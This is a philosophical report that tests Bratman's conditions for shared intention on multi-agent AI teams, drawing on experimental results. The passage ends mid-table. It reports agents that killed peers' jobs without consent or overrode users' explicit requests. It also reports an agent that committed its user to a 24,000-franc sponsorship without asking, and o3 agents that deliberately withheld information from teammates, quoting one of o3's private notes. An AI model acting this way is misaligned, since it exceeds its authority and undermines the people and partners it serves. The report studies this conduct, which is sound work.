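# Meshing Subplans and Mutual Responsiveness as Tests for Shared Intention among AI Agents

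## Bratman's account of shared intention

Two or more agents have a shared intention when they intend to do something together, rather than each intending only a part. Two people who paint a house together have a shared intention, unlike two painters who happen to be working on neighbouring houses. Philosophers of action disagree about what makes the difference. The most developed answer comes from Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, who has refined it over about three decades. He builds shared intention from the ordinary intentions of individuals, certain relations between those intentions, and what the individuals know about them.

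Bratman had people in mind, but he states his conditions in terms of what plans do, so they can also be applied to AI agents that write plans and act on them. Developers now run teams of these agents, which divide a task, write down how they will do it and revise their plans as they work. It is an open question whether the members of such a team ever intend to do the job together, or whether each only does its own job alongside the others. Bratman's conditions break that question into parts that an observer can check.

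Each agent is built around a language model, which by itself takes in text and returns text. According to Yao (2026), in a tort law paper titled *Acting with AI*, a model becomes an agent when it is given tools such as web search and code execution, memory that lasts from one step to the next, and a loop in which the system sets subgoals, checks results and continues. The software that supplies these is called the harness. An agent's context is the text available to the model at a given step, including its instructions, the messages it has received and its own earlier notes. In an agent team, two or more agents, each with its own context, work on linked tasks. They communicate through a message channel, which may be direct messages or a file that all of them can read. Many teams also have an orchestrator, which is an agent or an ordinary program that splits the task and assigns the parts.

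### Intentions as partial plans

Bratman's theory begins with one person's plans. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives the example of a plan to visit a sister in Boston next month. The plan leaves much open, such as how to get from the airport to the sister's house, which the traveller can trust herself to settle later. But it already shapes her thinking. She needs an airline ticket, and a ticket to Paris is no longer an option. Bratman calls such plans partial. People make them because they have limited capacity to work out details in advance and limited knowledge of the circumstances they will meet.

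Three norms govern how a planner fills in a partial plan. Her plans must be consistent, meaning that she could carry out all of them if her beliefs are true. They must be means-end coherent, so if she intends to be in Boston, she has to settle in good time on a way of getting there. And they should be stable, so that she does not reconsider them without new information. A planner who violates these norms can be criticized as irrational. For Bratman, an intention is part of such a planning system.

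Intentions differ from desires and beliefs. Bratman (2008) explains in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* that a person can, without being irrational, want two things she knows she cannot have together. A socially awkward guest who believes he will offend someone at a party does not have to work out how to do it, as he would if he intended to. If an option would prevent some outcome, someone who merely believed the outcome would happen can take the option and update the belief, while someone who intended the outcome is under pressure to reject the option. These differences affect later reasoning and action, so an observer has some hope of finding them in a record of an agent's work.

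### Walking alongside and walking together

Bratman borrows his main contrast, between walking together and merely walking alongside someone, from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. People on a crowded pavement adjust their pace and avoid collisions without walking together. In Bratman's version, two companions walk down Fifth Avenue and a third man, the Stranger, keeps level with them. All three walk at about the same speed without bumping into one another, but only the companions are walking together.

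Bratman argues that people can coordinate smoothly and openly without sharing an intention. He therefore rejects a game-theoretic explanation of the difference between the companions and the Stranger, on which each companion does what best serves his own ends given what the other is doing, and both know this. The same is true of the Stranger, who may also be responding sensibly and openly to the people beside him. He might even be looking for a way to thwart the companions' progress. Knowing he cannot stop them, he expects them to keep walking and adapts to it, but he does not intend it, and he would act differently if he had a chance to block them.

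Movements alone also can't show whether people are acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts the philosopher John Searle's example of people scattered about a park who run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. A dance troupe in the same park could make exactly the same movements as part of a piece, but only the dancers would be acting together.

On Bratman's view, the companions differ from the Stranger in having a shared intention. He identifies shared intention by its roles, which are to coordinate the parties' actions and plans and to give them a framework for bargaining. The course notes *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* illustrate this with two people who share an intention to cook dinner. They may have to negotiate about the dish, but they assume that they are cooking it together, and each then brings ingredients that complement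 the other's. Bratman aims to find a structure of individual attitudes that would play these roles.

Bratman's two main rivals think that shared intention can't be built from ordinary individual intentions. Searle holds that each participant has a "we-intention", a primitive attitude different in kind from an individual intention, which a person could have even if she were hallucinating her partners. Gilbert holds that shared intention requires a joint commitment, which no party can rescind alone and which entitles each to the others' performance. Bratman agrees that such obligations are common but denies that acting together requires them.

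### The conditions

Bratman first set out his account in full in 1992, in a paper on what he called shared cooperative activity. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, identifies the three features with which that paper opens: the participants respond to one another, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting one another in it. Bratman then asked which attitudes would produce these features, and arrived at intentions in favour of the activity, subplans that mesh, and common knowledge. He also required a readiness to help, but weakened this condition so that participants need only be ready to help in at least one relevant circumstance.

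A paper of 1993 moved from the activity to the intention behind it. Let J stand for the joint activity, such as painting the house. You and I share an intention to J, according to the 1993 paper, if:

- I intend that we J, and you intend that we J;
- each of us intends that we J because of, and in accordance with, both of these intentions and meshing subplans that belong to them;
- all of this is common knowledge between us.

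A subplan is one agent's more detailed plan for how J, or the agent's part in J, is to go. Subplans mesh when they can all be carried out together. J needs a neutral description, because the account would be circular if "walking together" already meant walking with a shared intention. Bratman therefore uses a sense in which even the Stranger walks together with the companions.

Shared intention requires more than each person intending that they J. Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, imagines four people whose apartments open onto one courtyard. Each has learned that the other three practise the national anthem at six o'clock with the windows open, and each intends that the four of them sing it together by joining in. None of them knows that the others have learned this too. They sing the anthem together, but they do not intentionally sing it together, because none of them plans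 on the others knowingly taking part.

Bratman added conditions in later work, chiefly that the intentions depend on one another for their persistence. His 2014 book *Shared Agency* compresses the result into a thesis that Ludwig sets out under five headings:

- Intention condition: each agent intends that they J, and intends that they J by way of both agents' intentions, by way of mutual responsiveness in subplan and action, and so by way of subplans that mesh.
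- Belief condition: each believes that if both intentions persist they will J in this way, and that each intention depends on the other for its persistence.
- Interdependence condition: the intentions do in fact depend on each other in this way.
- Common knowledge condition: the agents have common knowledge of all the conditions on shared intention, this one included.
- Mutual responsiveness condition: the shared intention leads to their J-ing by way of public mutual responsiveness, in intention and action, that tracks J.

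On Bratman's account, the intention, belief, interdependence and common knowledge conditions are together sufficient for shared intention. Mutual responsiveness links that intention to what the agents then do, and Bratman calls the requirement on this link the connection condition. He also uses the interdependence condition in answering critics who doubt that one person can settle, and so intend, what two people do.

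The 1992 commitment to help is missing from the compressed list because Bratman thinks he can derive most of it. Suppose two people intend to travel to Boston together and one of them cannot manage his luggage. His companion intends that they both travel, so his getting onto the plane is part of her own end. She is therefore under rational pressure to help him, because of means-end coherence, and to avoid anything that would stop him from boarding, because of consistency. These norms already govern her private plans, and here they apply to an intention with an unusual content, so no special social norm is needed. Bratman's central claim is that when all the parties have intentions with this content, in these circumstances, and plan rationally, they will normally act together. They need not have the same reasons. In an example from the slides of a lecture by Bratman (2014), one person joins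 in painting a house because he cannot stand the colour and the other because she cannot stand the mildew.

One of Bratman's conditions for shared intention is common knowledge. In his 2008 draft, agents have common knowledge of a fact when each knows it, and when both the fact and their knowledge of it are out in the open among them. Each could then work out that the other knows it, that the other can work out that she knows it, and so on without a fixed limit. He leaves the exact analysis open. His 2022 formulation requires only that the conditions be out in the open "to a large extent", so that each participant could find out about them from evidence. Common knowledge matters in practice because people who share an intention usually go on to plan together how to carry it out, and for that they have to know that they share it. Two agents that can both read a file with the task and each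 other's plans have access to such evidence, but an agent does not if its context contains only its own assignment and it has no means of looking up the rest.

### Sufficient, not necessary

Bratman claims that his conditions are sufficient for shared intention, but not that they are necessary. He calls this a strategy of sufficiency. According to *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, he offered the 1992 conditions as individually necessary and jointly sufficient, then weakened the claim in 1997, when he allowed that shared intention might be "multiply realizable". The weaker claim is enough for his purpose, because one set of sufficient conditions can show that acting together need not involve anything fundamentally discontinuous with individual planning.

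A team that fails a condition may therefore still share an intention. To conclude that a team has no shared intention because it fails the interdependence condition is to treat that condition as necessary, which Bratman never says in his later work. In some human cases, too, a condition fails and people still seem to act together. Ludwig mentions saboteurs who are under orders not to contact one another during a mission and so cannot respond to each other. He also cites Bratman's example of two admirers of Ayn Rand who sing a duet, although neither intends to help if the other falters.

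Ludwig goes further and asks whether the belief, interdependence and common knowledge conditions belong in the account at all. When the stakes are high, people might rationally form the intentions that Bratman describes while doubting both that they will succeed and that their intentions depend on each other. If they succeed anyway, in the way they intended, it is hard to deny that they acted together intentionally. Adding the further conditions does no logical harm, but the same is true of an irrelevant condition, such as requiring everyone to wear an orange hat. Ludwig grants that the extra conditions, unlike the hats, make the structure more stable, but he distinguishes what stabilizes a shared intention from what constitutes one.

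This dispute affects how much a failed test should count. An agent team that lacks common knowledge or persistence interdependence has failed a condition that a sympathetic critic would drop. The failure is far more serious if the members do not intend that they J and each intends only to finish its own part, because the team then lacks the element on which Bratman and Ludwig both build. Even then, one should ask whether something else might play the same role. Bratman allows that different psychological mechanisms could do what his building blocks do in the model, and says that the building blocks serve to specify what that role is.

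A positive result would in principle be more direct, because the theory implies that a team has a shared intention if it meets all the conditions. But it is hard to establish that the conditions hold.

### Intending mesh and achieving it

The intention condition requires agents to intend that their subplans mesh, which they can do without managing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* points out that, under the 1993 account, people could share an intention even if they failed utterly in their attempts to mesh. Shared activity is more demanding because the intentions have to lead to the activity through mutual responsiveness. Bratman accepts that mesh can come late. If one of us intends to go to New York by car and the other by train, a shared intention to go there together puts us under pressure to resolve the conflict. His 2014 slides note that the intention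 in favour of mesh can frame the bargaining when there is not yet mesh.

Ludwig describes a case in which Sue and Jake agree to paint a house together, starting on opposite sides and both working clockwise. They miscommunicate, and Jake starts further round than Sue thinks. Each paints until reaching the other's starting point. Their subplans do not mesh at every level of detail, yet they plausibly paint the house together and do so intentionally. Ludwig concludes that the intended mesh should allow a margin for error.

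Subplans can also mesh when nobody intends them to, and this converse case matters more for agent teams. An orchestrator might give two agents separate files to edit, so that their plans would be unlikely to conflict whatever either agent thought about the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why shared intention among human beings requires an intention to mesh: if the fit were accidental, and the parties were not at all disposed to restore it when it broke down, they would lack the cooperative attitude that shared activity involves. Observed mesh is therefore only indirect evidence of an intention to mesh. The evidence is stronger when other explanations of the fit are unlikely, but in software they are often quite likely.

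An agent's own statements are not decisive either. Bratman does not require people to have the full content of these intentions consciously in mind. They may think only "we're doing this together", with the rest implicit in their dispositions, including a disposition to react with something like "oh darn it!" when they fail to support the other's role. By the same reasoning, an agent might intend mesh without ever mentioning it. An agent might also write "I will coordinate with my partner" and then ignore the partner. How agents respond when they discover that their plans clash is better evidence, and a run without a clash does not test that disposition.

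### Small groups without authority

Bratman restricts the theory to what he calls modest sociality, meaning small-scale shared agency without asymmetric authority. This includes a duet or a conversation between two people, but not an orchestra with a conductor, a language teacher guiding a novice through a conversation, or a school trip led by a teacher. He hopes that the small cases will help explain larger ones such as law and democracy, but he sets those aside and notes that interlocking and interdependence become more complicated as groups grow.

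This leaves a large share of agent teams outside the cases the theory was meant for. An orchestrator that assigns tasks and can overrule the agents under it is more like a conductor than a fellow singer. If such a team fails Bratman's conditions, that is little evidence against the theory or the team, because he never offered the conditions for groups of that kind. The clearest test cases are small teams of peers that have a channel for negotiation and a common end, meaning a J that every agent in the team has received or adopted. Two worker agents under one orchestrator may still qualify as a pair if neither has authority over the other and they are free to settle some of the work between themselves, though how much is a matter of judgement.

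### When an agent's plan counts as an intention

Bratman's account of shared intention applies only to agents that can have intentions. The working assumption is that any plan that functions to guide an agent's later reasoning and action counts as an intention. Bratman's lecture lists the roles such a plan plays: it settles on an option, resists reconsideration, poses the problem of how to carry it out, filters out incompatible options, and guides action. Suppose a coding agent writes early in a task that it will store the data in a particular format. The note counts as an intention if the agent later looks for ways to produce that format, turns down a library that cannot read it, and keeps to the choice until some new fact gives it reason to change. It does not count if it stays in the context but the agent proceeds as though it were not there.

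The assumption is close to Bratman's own method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his strategy for groups as an application of functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state of a certain kind is the role it plays. Philosophers in the tradition of Elizabeth Anscombe would reject the assumption, because they understand intention through intentional action and not as a psychological attitude. For them, looking for states with the right role is the wrong approach. A stricter follower of Bratman could also object. Bratman says that planning agents normally accept the norms of consistency and coherence and that this acceptance guides them, but an agent whose output merely conforms to the norms might not accept anything. He also holds that a subject of intention needs a more or less coherent web of other attitudes, and it is debatable whether a program that exists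 only for the length of one task has such a web. This report sets these objections aside, without answering them, to examine the other conditions, so any verdict that relies on the functional reading is conditional on it.

Agents can have intentions of this functional kind without having shared intentions. Bratman allows that there may be creatures who plan as individuals and are good at strategic interaction but have no capacity for shared intention. A team of capable AI agents could consist of such creatures.

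Yao uses Bratman's 1992 conditions to examine who should bear liability when an AI agent causes harm, but denies that current AI systems meet them. Yao holds that these systems do not form we-intentions, have no normative commitments and cannot take part in genuine common knowledge, so that what users experience as cooperation is a "functional illusion". The paper treats the conditions as "diagnostic rather than constitutive". In one of its cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking opportunity, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The conditions help to locate the fault, because one can ask whether the sponsorship was ever part of a plan that the user and agent shared, or only a route that the agent chose without asking him.

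That denial is a premise of the legal argument, not a finding about agents. It also relies on Searle's notion of a we-intention, which Bratman's account doesn't use. Yao's method carries over to teams of agents better than the denial does. The paper uses the log of the interaction as its main evidence and looks there for the point at which the parties' plans diverged. Yao's cases pair a human with an agent, and much of the human's planning never reaches the log. In a team of only agents, the log can hold every member's written plans and messages, though not the computation that produced them.

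## Interlocking intentions: wanting the job done through the other's will

Suppose two people each intend that they go to New York together, and one plans to bring this about by forcing the other into the trunk of a car. If the plan works, they arrive together, as each intended. But they never shared an intention to go, because the kidnapper's plan would have worked just as well if the victim had wanted to stay at home.

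Bratman uses cases of this kind to show that it is not enough for each person to intend that they J. Each must also intend that they J partly by way of the other's intention that they J. Bratman says that intentions related in this way interlock. The kidnapper's intention does not interlock with the victim's, because the kidnapper's plan does not rely on the victim's intention. Both people must meet the condition, so a passenger who is counting on the driver's goodwill does not share an intention with a driver who plans to tie the passenger up.

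A simpler theory, without the extra condition, would ask only that each person intend the trip and act on that intention. This excludes the completed kidnapping, because a victim in a trunk is not acting on his own intention to travel, but it doesn't deal with the period before it. While the kidnapper waits for his chance, both people already intend the trip. They still have no basis for settling the route or the departure time together, because the kidnapper has no use for the other person's agreement.

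### What keeps the two intentions going

Bratman also requires persistence interdependence, which means that, other things equal, each person's intention that they J lasts if and only if the other's does. He mentions possible grounds for this. The trip may be no fun alone, each may need the other's help to board the plane, or they may have exchanged promises that oblige each to continue for as long as the other does.

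None of these grounds is guaranteed in an agent team. A capable agent can often do the whole task itself, so it does not need its partner the way the traveller does. Each agent's intention probably persists simply because the same instructions stay in its context. Two such intentions will last equally long without either depending on the other, so an observer who sees both agents work to the end cannot tell whether their intentions were interdependent. The observer would need to see a case in which one intention ends early.

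### Who settles what we do?

Bratman also uses interdependence to answer a well-known objection, that nobody can intend something that is partly another person's to decide. Velleman (1997), in *How To Share An Intention*, begins by distinguishing intentions from goals. An academic can aim at both a research fellowship and a visiting professorship for the same year because other people will decide, even though she knows she cannot have both, but she cannot rationally plan on both. For Velleman, an intention settles a question that is up to the person who has it.

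Suppose you and I are about to lift a heavy sofa. If I intend that we lift it, I seem to settle what you will do as well as what I will do. But I can't settle your part and also leave it up to you. The model, as Velleman puts it, seems to require "more discretion than there is to go around". If each of us settled only whether to lift our own end, we would both have the goal of getting the sofa off the ground, but neither of us would intend it in the strict sense.

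Bratman replies that I can settle what we do if I can predict how you will respond to my intention. Given persistence interdependence, I can be fairly confident that you will intend the trip in part because I do, and that our intentions will lead us to take it. So if I go on intending that we travel, we will, other things equal, and the same is true of you. Neither of us takes over the other's decision, because each of us responds to the other's intention by forming and keeping our own. Velleman concedes in a footnote that this refutes the objection as he first stated it, and keeps only the weaker complaint that describing what "we" intend restates the problem before solving it.

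Velleman's own solution is that each person intends to act on condition that the other intends likewise. Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, argues that such a pair of intentions commits neither person to anything. If my intention depends on yours and yours depends on mine, then mine depends on itself. Roth compares this to intending to give you $1,000 so long as I don't snap my fingers in the next minute, a commitment I can escape whenever I like. Two agents that each write "I will start once you confirm" have the same problem, since both can keep their word by doing nothing. Bratman's intentions avoid it because their content includes no such condition, and each depends on the other only for how long it lasts.

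Roth also objects to a predictive strategy that is inspired by Bratman's reply but not identical to it. In Roth's view, someone who is deciding what to do can't fully step back and treat the outcome as something to predict. The prediction that was supposed to make the intention possible may therefore disrupt the reasoning that leads to the intention.

Prediction may be easy for agent teams, since two copies of one model with the same instructions have good grounds for expecting each other to carry on. But Bratman's reply also requires each agent to carry on partly because the other does. An orchestrator avoids the settling problem because it has the authority to decide for the agents under it, but that authority also puts it outside the cases Bratman set out to explain.

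### Acting directly on another's intention

Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, offers an alternative based on authority rather than prediction. Suppose one person intends that another do some shopping. Roth thinks the second person can sometimes act on that intention directly, just as people act on what they decided yesterday without reopening the question. On the usual view, the second person would first have to decide to go for reasons of his own. On Roth's view, he does intend to go, but the first person made the decision, so if someone asks him why he is going, he may soon have to refer them to the first person.

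This describes a familiar pattern in team programming. One agent decides how a function will be called, and its partner writes code that calls it that way without revisiting the choice. But a language model might do the same because it tends to follow instructions in its context, and the design of the message channel can make this hard to rule out. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), the harness delivered direct messages between agents as user messages, the form in which a model normally receives its instructions. An agent that complies with such a message may be deferring to a partner or just treating the partner as its user.

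Roth also holds that participants have commitments to one another. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack pulls ahead, Sue can complain in a way that a bystander can't. But Roth thinks Gilbert is too strict in forbidding participants to leave unilaterally. He lets a participant withdraw or change the plan without the others' agreement in some circumstances, though they may challenge the decision. Bratman's account does not require such obligations, so an agent that leaves without telling the others has not necessarily wronged anyone.

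### Signs in an agent's work

An agent whose intention interlocks with its partner's treats the partner's part as the partner's job and wants the partner to succeed at it. The table applies this to four situations that come up in teams.

| Situation | Supports the partner's intention | Bypasses it |
|---|---|---|
| The partner has taken on a part | Leaves it to the partner, or proposes a change | Does it anyway, without asking |
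| The partner has finished a part | Builds on the result and reports any faults | Overwrites it or writes a private substitute |
| The partner needs something | Supplies it, even when nobody rewards this | Withholds it or bargains over it |
| The partner withdraws | Stops, renegotiates or makes a new plan | Carries on with its own part as before |

These signs differ in strength. Leaving a partner's files alone is weak evidence, because an agent with no interest in the partner, or no permission to edit the files, would do the same. Helping a partner who is stuck is stronger evidence, especially if the agent has to interrupt its own work. Redoing a partner's part can be innocent when the part is broken and the deadline is near, provided the agent first raised the problem or tried to help.

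The result of the team's work is a poor guide to whether its members shared an intention. The kidnapper gets both people to New York, and an agent that overrides its partner may likewise deliver a good program.

### The common-end check

How to interpret these signs depends on whether the experimenter gave every agent a common end or gave each only a private task. Agents with private tasks have no J to intend. If they ignore or obstruct one another, they are like two painters on neighbouring houses who quarrel over a ladder, and their behaviour is little evidence of whether they could share an intention. If every agent received a common end and some still act as though they had only their own tasks, their failure is better evidence.

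*Worse Together* shows why the check matters. Paliskara and colleagues gave each agent its own user to serve, with no built-in shared goal, and made the users compete for a resource. In one environment, between 4 and 16 simulated researchers each asked an agent to run a queue of jobs on an overnight computing budget too small for all the jobs. Agents could message one another and kill one another's jobs. Agents running OpenAI's GPT models or Qwen3.8-max killed or cut back a peer's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode on average. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Claude Opus 5 agents never did. A Claude model judged whether the peer had consented, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones, so the comparison between companies' models needs some caution.

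These agents had no common end, so killing a colleague's job without asking was not a failure of shared intention, even though it looks like a clear case of bypassing the colleague's will. It may even have served the agent's own user well. Episodes with such interference also usually scored higher for the group as a whole than episodes of the same scenario without it, which confirms that a group can do well without its members respecting each other's plans.

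The same paper's personal assistant environment is harder to classify. Groups of users delegated one shared food order or lodging booking to their agents, which comes closer to a common end, although each user still had separate wishes. One user made an explicit request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 65 to 77 per cent of team episodes, depending on the model, at least one agent made an edit that went against the request. This may be partly because some agents had not seen the request. Someone had nearly always sent it to the agent that placed the final order, but in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases did it reach that agent's context before the agent committed the order. The final order followed the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when it had arrived by then, and 19 to 36 per cent of the time when it had not. An agent can't leave a matter to its partner if it does not yet know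 what the partner wants, so experimenters have to record what each agent had read when it acted.

A common standard may also improve results without anyone in charge. In another environment, four agents competed to get code changes merged before a deadline. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 81 per cent of the best possible value. They achieved about 97 per cent when a lead directed them and every agent knew the release manager's priority order, and about as much when they knew the order but had no lead. The agents may only have been following that order, so this result does not show that they adopted a common goal.

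### Help that costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ran an experiment that passes the check. Ten agents, all using the same model, worked for a fictional company over 20 rounds. Each agent's instructions were to cooperate with the others to maximise the whole system's revenue. Every agent had two tasks at a time. Each task needed four out of 100 pieces of information, and a public directory listed who held which piece. Agents could request and send as many pieces as they liked, and a sender kept its own copy. Only the agent that submitted a task earned revenue from it, so a sender lost nothing and earned nothing by sending a piece.

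A simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits at once completed 204 tasks on average. Yadav and colleagues used this as the ceiling and ran each of eight models five times. They then automated one side of the exchange. In one version, software made all the requests, and the agents had to decide whether to answer. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents had to ask and submit. Another version paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task.

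| Model | Ordinary run (% of ceiling) | Requests automated (%) | Answers automated (%) | Change in tasks with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | +1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | −4.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | +19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | +46.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | +74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | +9.6% |
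| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | +190.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | +20.3% |

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest failure. It came close to the ceiling when the software answered requests for it, which shows that it could ask for information and submit tasks. The team did badly when o3 had to answer others itself. Yadav and colleagues searched the private notes that agents wrote before acting, and found explicit mentions of withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first in 39.3 per cent of o3's notes and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 note reads: "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." If every agent follows that policy, no agent sends anything, which is the deadlock Roth's argument about conditional intentions predicts.

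The effect of the bonus supports this reading. An agent that intends the group's revenue to be as high as possible already has a reason to send what a colleague needs, so a small private bonus should make little difference. It made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but o3's output almost tripled, from 34 tasks to 100. So o3 does not seem to have adopted the common end it was given. However, some of the failure may have come from not seeing what that end required, since a prompt that spelled out the best procedure, without any bonus, raised o3's output by 83 per cent and doubled GPT-5-mini's.

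Automated requests may have lowered o3-mini's score by crowding out its other work. Yadav and colleagues attribute any shortfall with automated requests to agents that withhold, delay or alter information, which seems premature, at least for o3-mini. Its notes contain almost no mention of withholding information (0.1 per cent), and it answered about three-quarters of the requests. But it submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks it could have completed, compared with 95 per cent in the ordinary run. Its score also fell by two-thirds when software made the requests, although it had been just as free to withhold information before.

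Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved as agents with interlocking intentions would, but the test was easy to pass. A model that answers every request it receives would behave the same way, even if the group's revenue was not among its goals. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### When a partner withdraws

There is much less evidence on persistence interdependence. A direct test would give two agents a common goal, let them begin, and then have one announce that it is leaving. We know of no such experiment, though one may exist.

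An agent that finishes the whole job alone has not necessarily failed the test. Its user presumably still wants the program, so the agent may drop the intention that both agents write it and form a new intention to write it alone. It would be stronger evidence of failure if the agent continued its own half unchanged and wrote code that calls a module nobody will now supply.

The nearest evidence concerns partners who change strategy without withdrawing. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* that agents frequently keep carrying out an outdated plan long after a partner has visibly switched to something else. They also measure how often an agent correctly estimates what its partner is doing but still fails to complement it. An agent with this fault could know that its partner had withdrawn and carry on regardless.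 But a partner who changes strategy is still pursuing J, so these results do not show what an agent does when its partner's intention ends.

Partners sometimes drop out by accident. Paliskara and colleagues simulated a clinic in which each caller had an agent, and the harness permanently retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. In teams of GPT-5.6-terra agents with no direct channel between them, this happened in 118 of 120 episodes. Seventy-five later calls to retired agents went unanswered, including callbacks from at least 63 urgent patients, none of whom got an appointment by the deadline. No other agent made those bookings in time, but the agents had only private tasks and may not have known that another agent had been retired.

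## When subplans mesh

A person can count on a partner's intention to J and still plan to stop the partner from doing it their way. Bratman imagines that I intend that we go to New York, partly through your own intention to go, but plan to trick you into taking the train although you intend to drive. Unlike the kidnapper, I rely on your intention to go, but I am not looking for a way of travelling that also fits your plans. To exclude such cases, Bratman requires each person to intend that they J by way of subplans that mesh.

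Bratman's house painters have subplans that don't mesh. Both intend that they paint the house together, but one plans to paint it all red and the other all blue, so they can't carry out both plans. *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* notes that in his earlier uses of such conflicts one person tricks the other, while in his 2014 book he says that people who share an intention would normally adjust one or both subplans, perhaps by bargaining, until they could carry out both.

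Suppose that one painter plans to use red paint and doesn't mind where it comes from, while the other plans to buy the cheapest paint at the nearest shop and doesn't mind what colour it is. These subplans also differ, but they mesh if the shop's cheapest paint comes in red, because the painters can then carry out both.

### A definition

Butterfill, in *Joint Action*, quotes the definition from Bratman's 2014 book, on which subplans mesh when the participants could successfully carry out all of them together. A simple formula makes this precise. Call any way that things could go from now until the work ends a course of events. For each agent i, let C(i) be the set of courses of events in which that agent's subplan succeeds, and let C(J) be the set in which J gets done. The subplans of n agents mesh if

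C(1) ∩ C(2) ∩ … ∩ C(n) ∩ C(J) ≠ ∅

The sign ∩ means the elements that the sets share, and ≠ ∅ means that there is at least one. So the formula means that at least one course of events carries out all the subplans and achieves J. No course of events does this for the red and blue painters.

The formula includes J because agents can sometimes carry out all their subplans without doing what they set out to do. If both painters plan to paint the front of the house and then go home for good, they can carry out their subplans, but they will not have painted the house, so their subplans do not mesh. However, subplans can mesh while they are still incomplete. If the painters have planned only the front and have not yet thought about the back, their subplans mesh because they can still paint the back afterwards.

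Subplans that mesh are compatible, but they need not be identical or complementary. The painters' subplans are identical if both plan on the same red paint. They are complementary if each supplies something that the other leaves out, as when one painter scrapes off the old paint and the other puts on the new. Subplans of either kind can still fail to mesh. Complementary subplans clash if the scraper plans to finish on Friday and the other painter plans to be done by Thursday. Two plans with the same wording can clash if each painter writes "I'll take the ladder first" and there is only one ladder. This could easily happen in an AI team, since two copies of one model with the same instructions may well write the same plan.

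Whether plans mesh also depends on facts that are not part of any of the plans. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) has a running example in which a household robot has the goal of buying groceries in the morning and buying cleaning equipment in the afternoon, but can afford only one of them. The paper's logic therefore gives a sequence of actions its own precondition, because one is difficult to derive from the preconditions of the separate actions. The robot is a single agent, but two agents that spend from one budget face the same problem.

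The robot example also shows that "possible" is a weak requirement. As van Zee and colleagues point out, the robot could make both purchases if it robbed a bank in between. Likewise, two agents' subplans could mesh under the formula because of a course of events that neither agent would accept. A test should count only courses of events that the agents could bring about with the time, tools and permissions they have, and without breaking their other commitments.

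Meshing subplans don't show that agents have a common end, either. Butterfill extends the definition to two people with different ends, J1 and J2. Their subplans mesh if there is some way for one to do J1 and the other to do J2 that carries out both subplans. He uses this extension to argue that Bratman's conditions are not sufficient for shared intention. Agents on a team can likewise have subplans that mesh even when their tasks are purely private, so the common-end check applies here too.

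### Three agents

Checking every pair of subplans does not show whether they all mesh. Suppose three painters share $100 for paint and each plans to spend $40. Any two can carry out their plans, but all three would need $120.

The same thing can happen when nothing is scarce. One painter plans to make the door the same colour as the shutters. A second plans to make the shutters the same colour as the window frames. A third plans to make the door a different colour from the window frames. Any two of these plans mesh, but the three together do not, because the first two make the door match the frames.

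If the painters compared plans only in pairs, each pair would find no conflict and might report that everything fitted. Someone would have to consider all three plans at once to see the problem. This is a reason to give AI agents a plan file that all of them can read, and for experimenters to be careful about inferring from logs of two-way agreements that a whole team's plans mesh.

### One function, two features

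Suppose a program contains this Python function, which sorts a list of words:

```python
def sort_words(words):
    return sorted(words)
```

Python puts capital letters before small ones, so the function turns "apple, Cherry, banana" into "Cherry, apple, banana". A developer asks agent A to make the sort ignore case, and agent B to make the same sort support descending order. Both agents know that the developer wants one function with both features. Agent A writes:

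```python
def sort_words(words):
    return sorted(words, key=str.lower)
```

Agent B writes:

```python
def sort_words(words, descending=False):
    return sorted(words, reverse=descending)
```

Each edit does what its author was asked to do. A's version returns "apple, banana, Cherry". B's version reverses the original order on request and returns "banana, apple, Cherry". But both agents changed the same line, so a standard tool for combining edits will report a conflict. If someone resolves it by keeping A's version, any call that asks for descending order will crash. If they keep B's version, capital letters come first again. A joint edit serves both agents:

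```python
def sort_words(words, descending=False):
    return sorted(words, key=str.lower, reverse=descending)
```

With descending order switched on, this returns "Cherry, banana, apple".

Whether the two subplans meshed before anyone wrote the joint edit depends on what each agent had committed to. If A planned only to make the sort ignore case and B planned only to support descending order, their subplans already meshed, since the joint edit carries out both. If each plan included the exact text of the last line, the subplans did not mesh. An observer can't tell from the conflict alone which description is right, because an agent may write a line one way without being committed to that wording. The observer would learn more from how the agent responds to a proposed joint edit.

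### Three levels of fit

Agents' plans for a shared program can fit together at three levels. At the most superficial level, their edits do not overlap, so software can combine them automatically. At the second, the agents also agree on interfaces, meaning the names, inputs and outputs through which one part of the program uses another. At the deepest, they agree on what the values mean and how each part behaves.

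| Level of fit | What has to fit | How work on the sort could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No overlapping edits | Where each agent writes | A and B both rewrite the last line |
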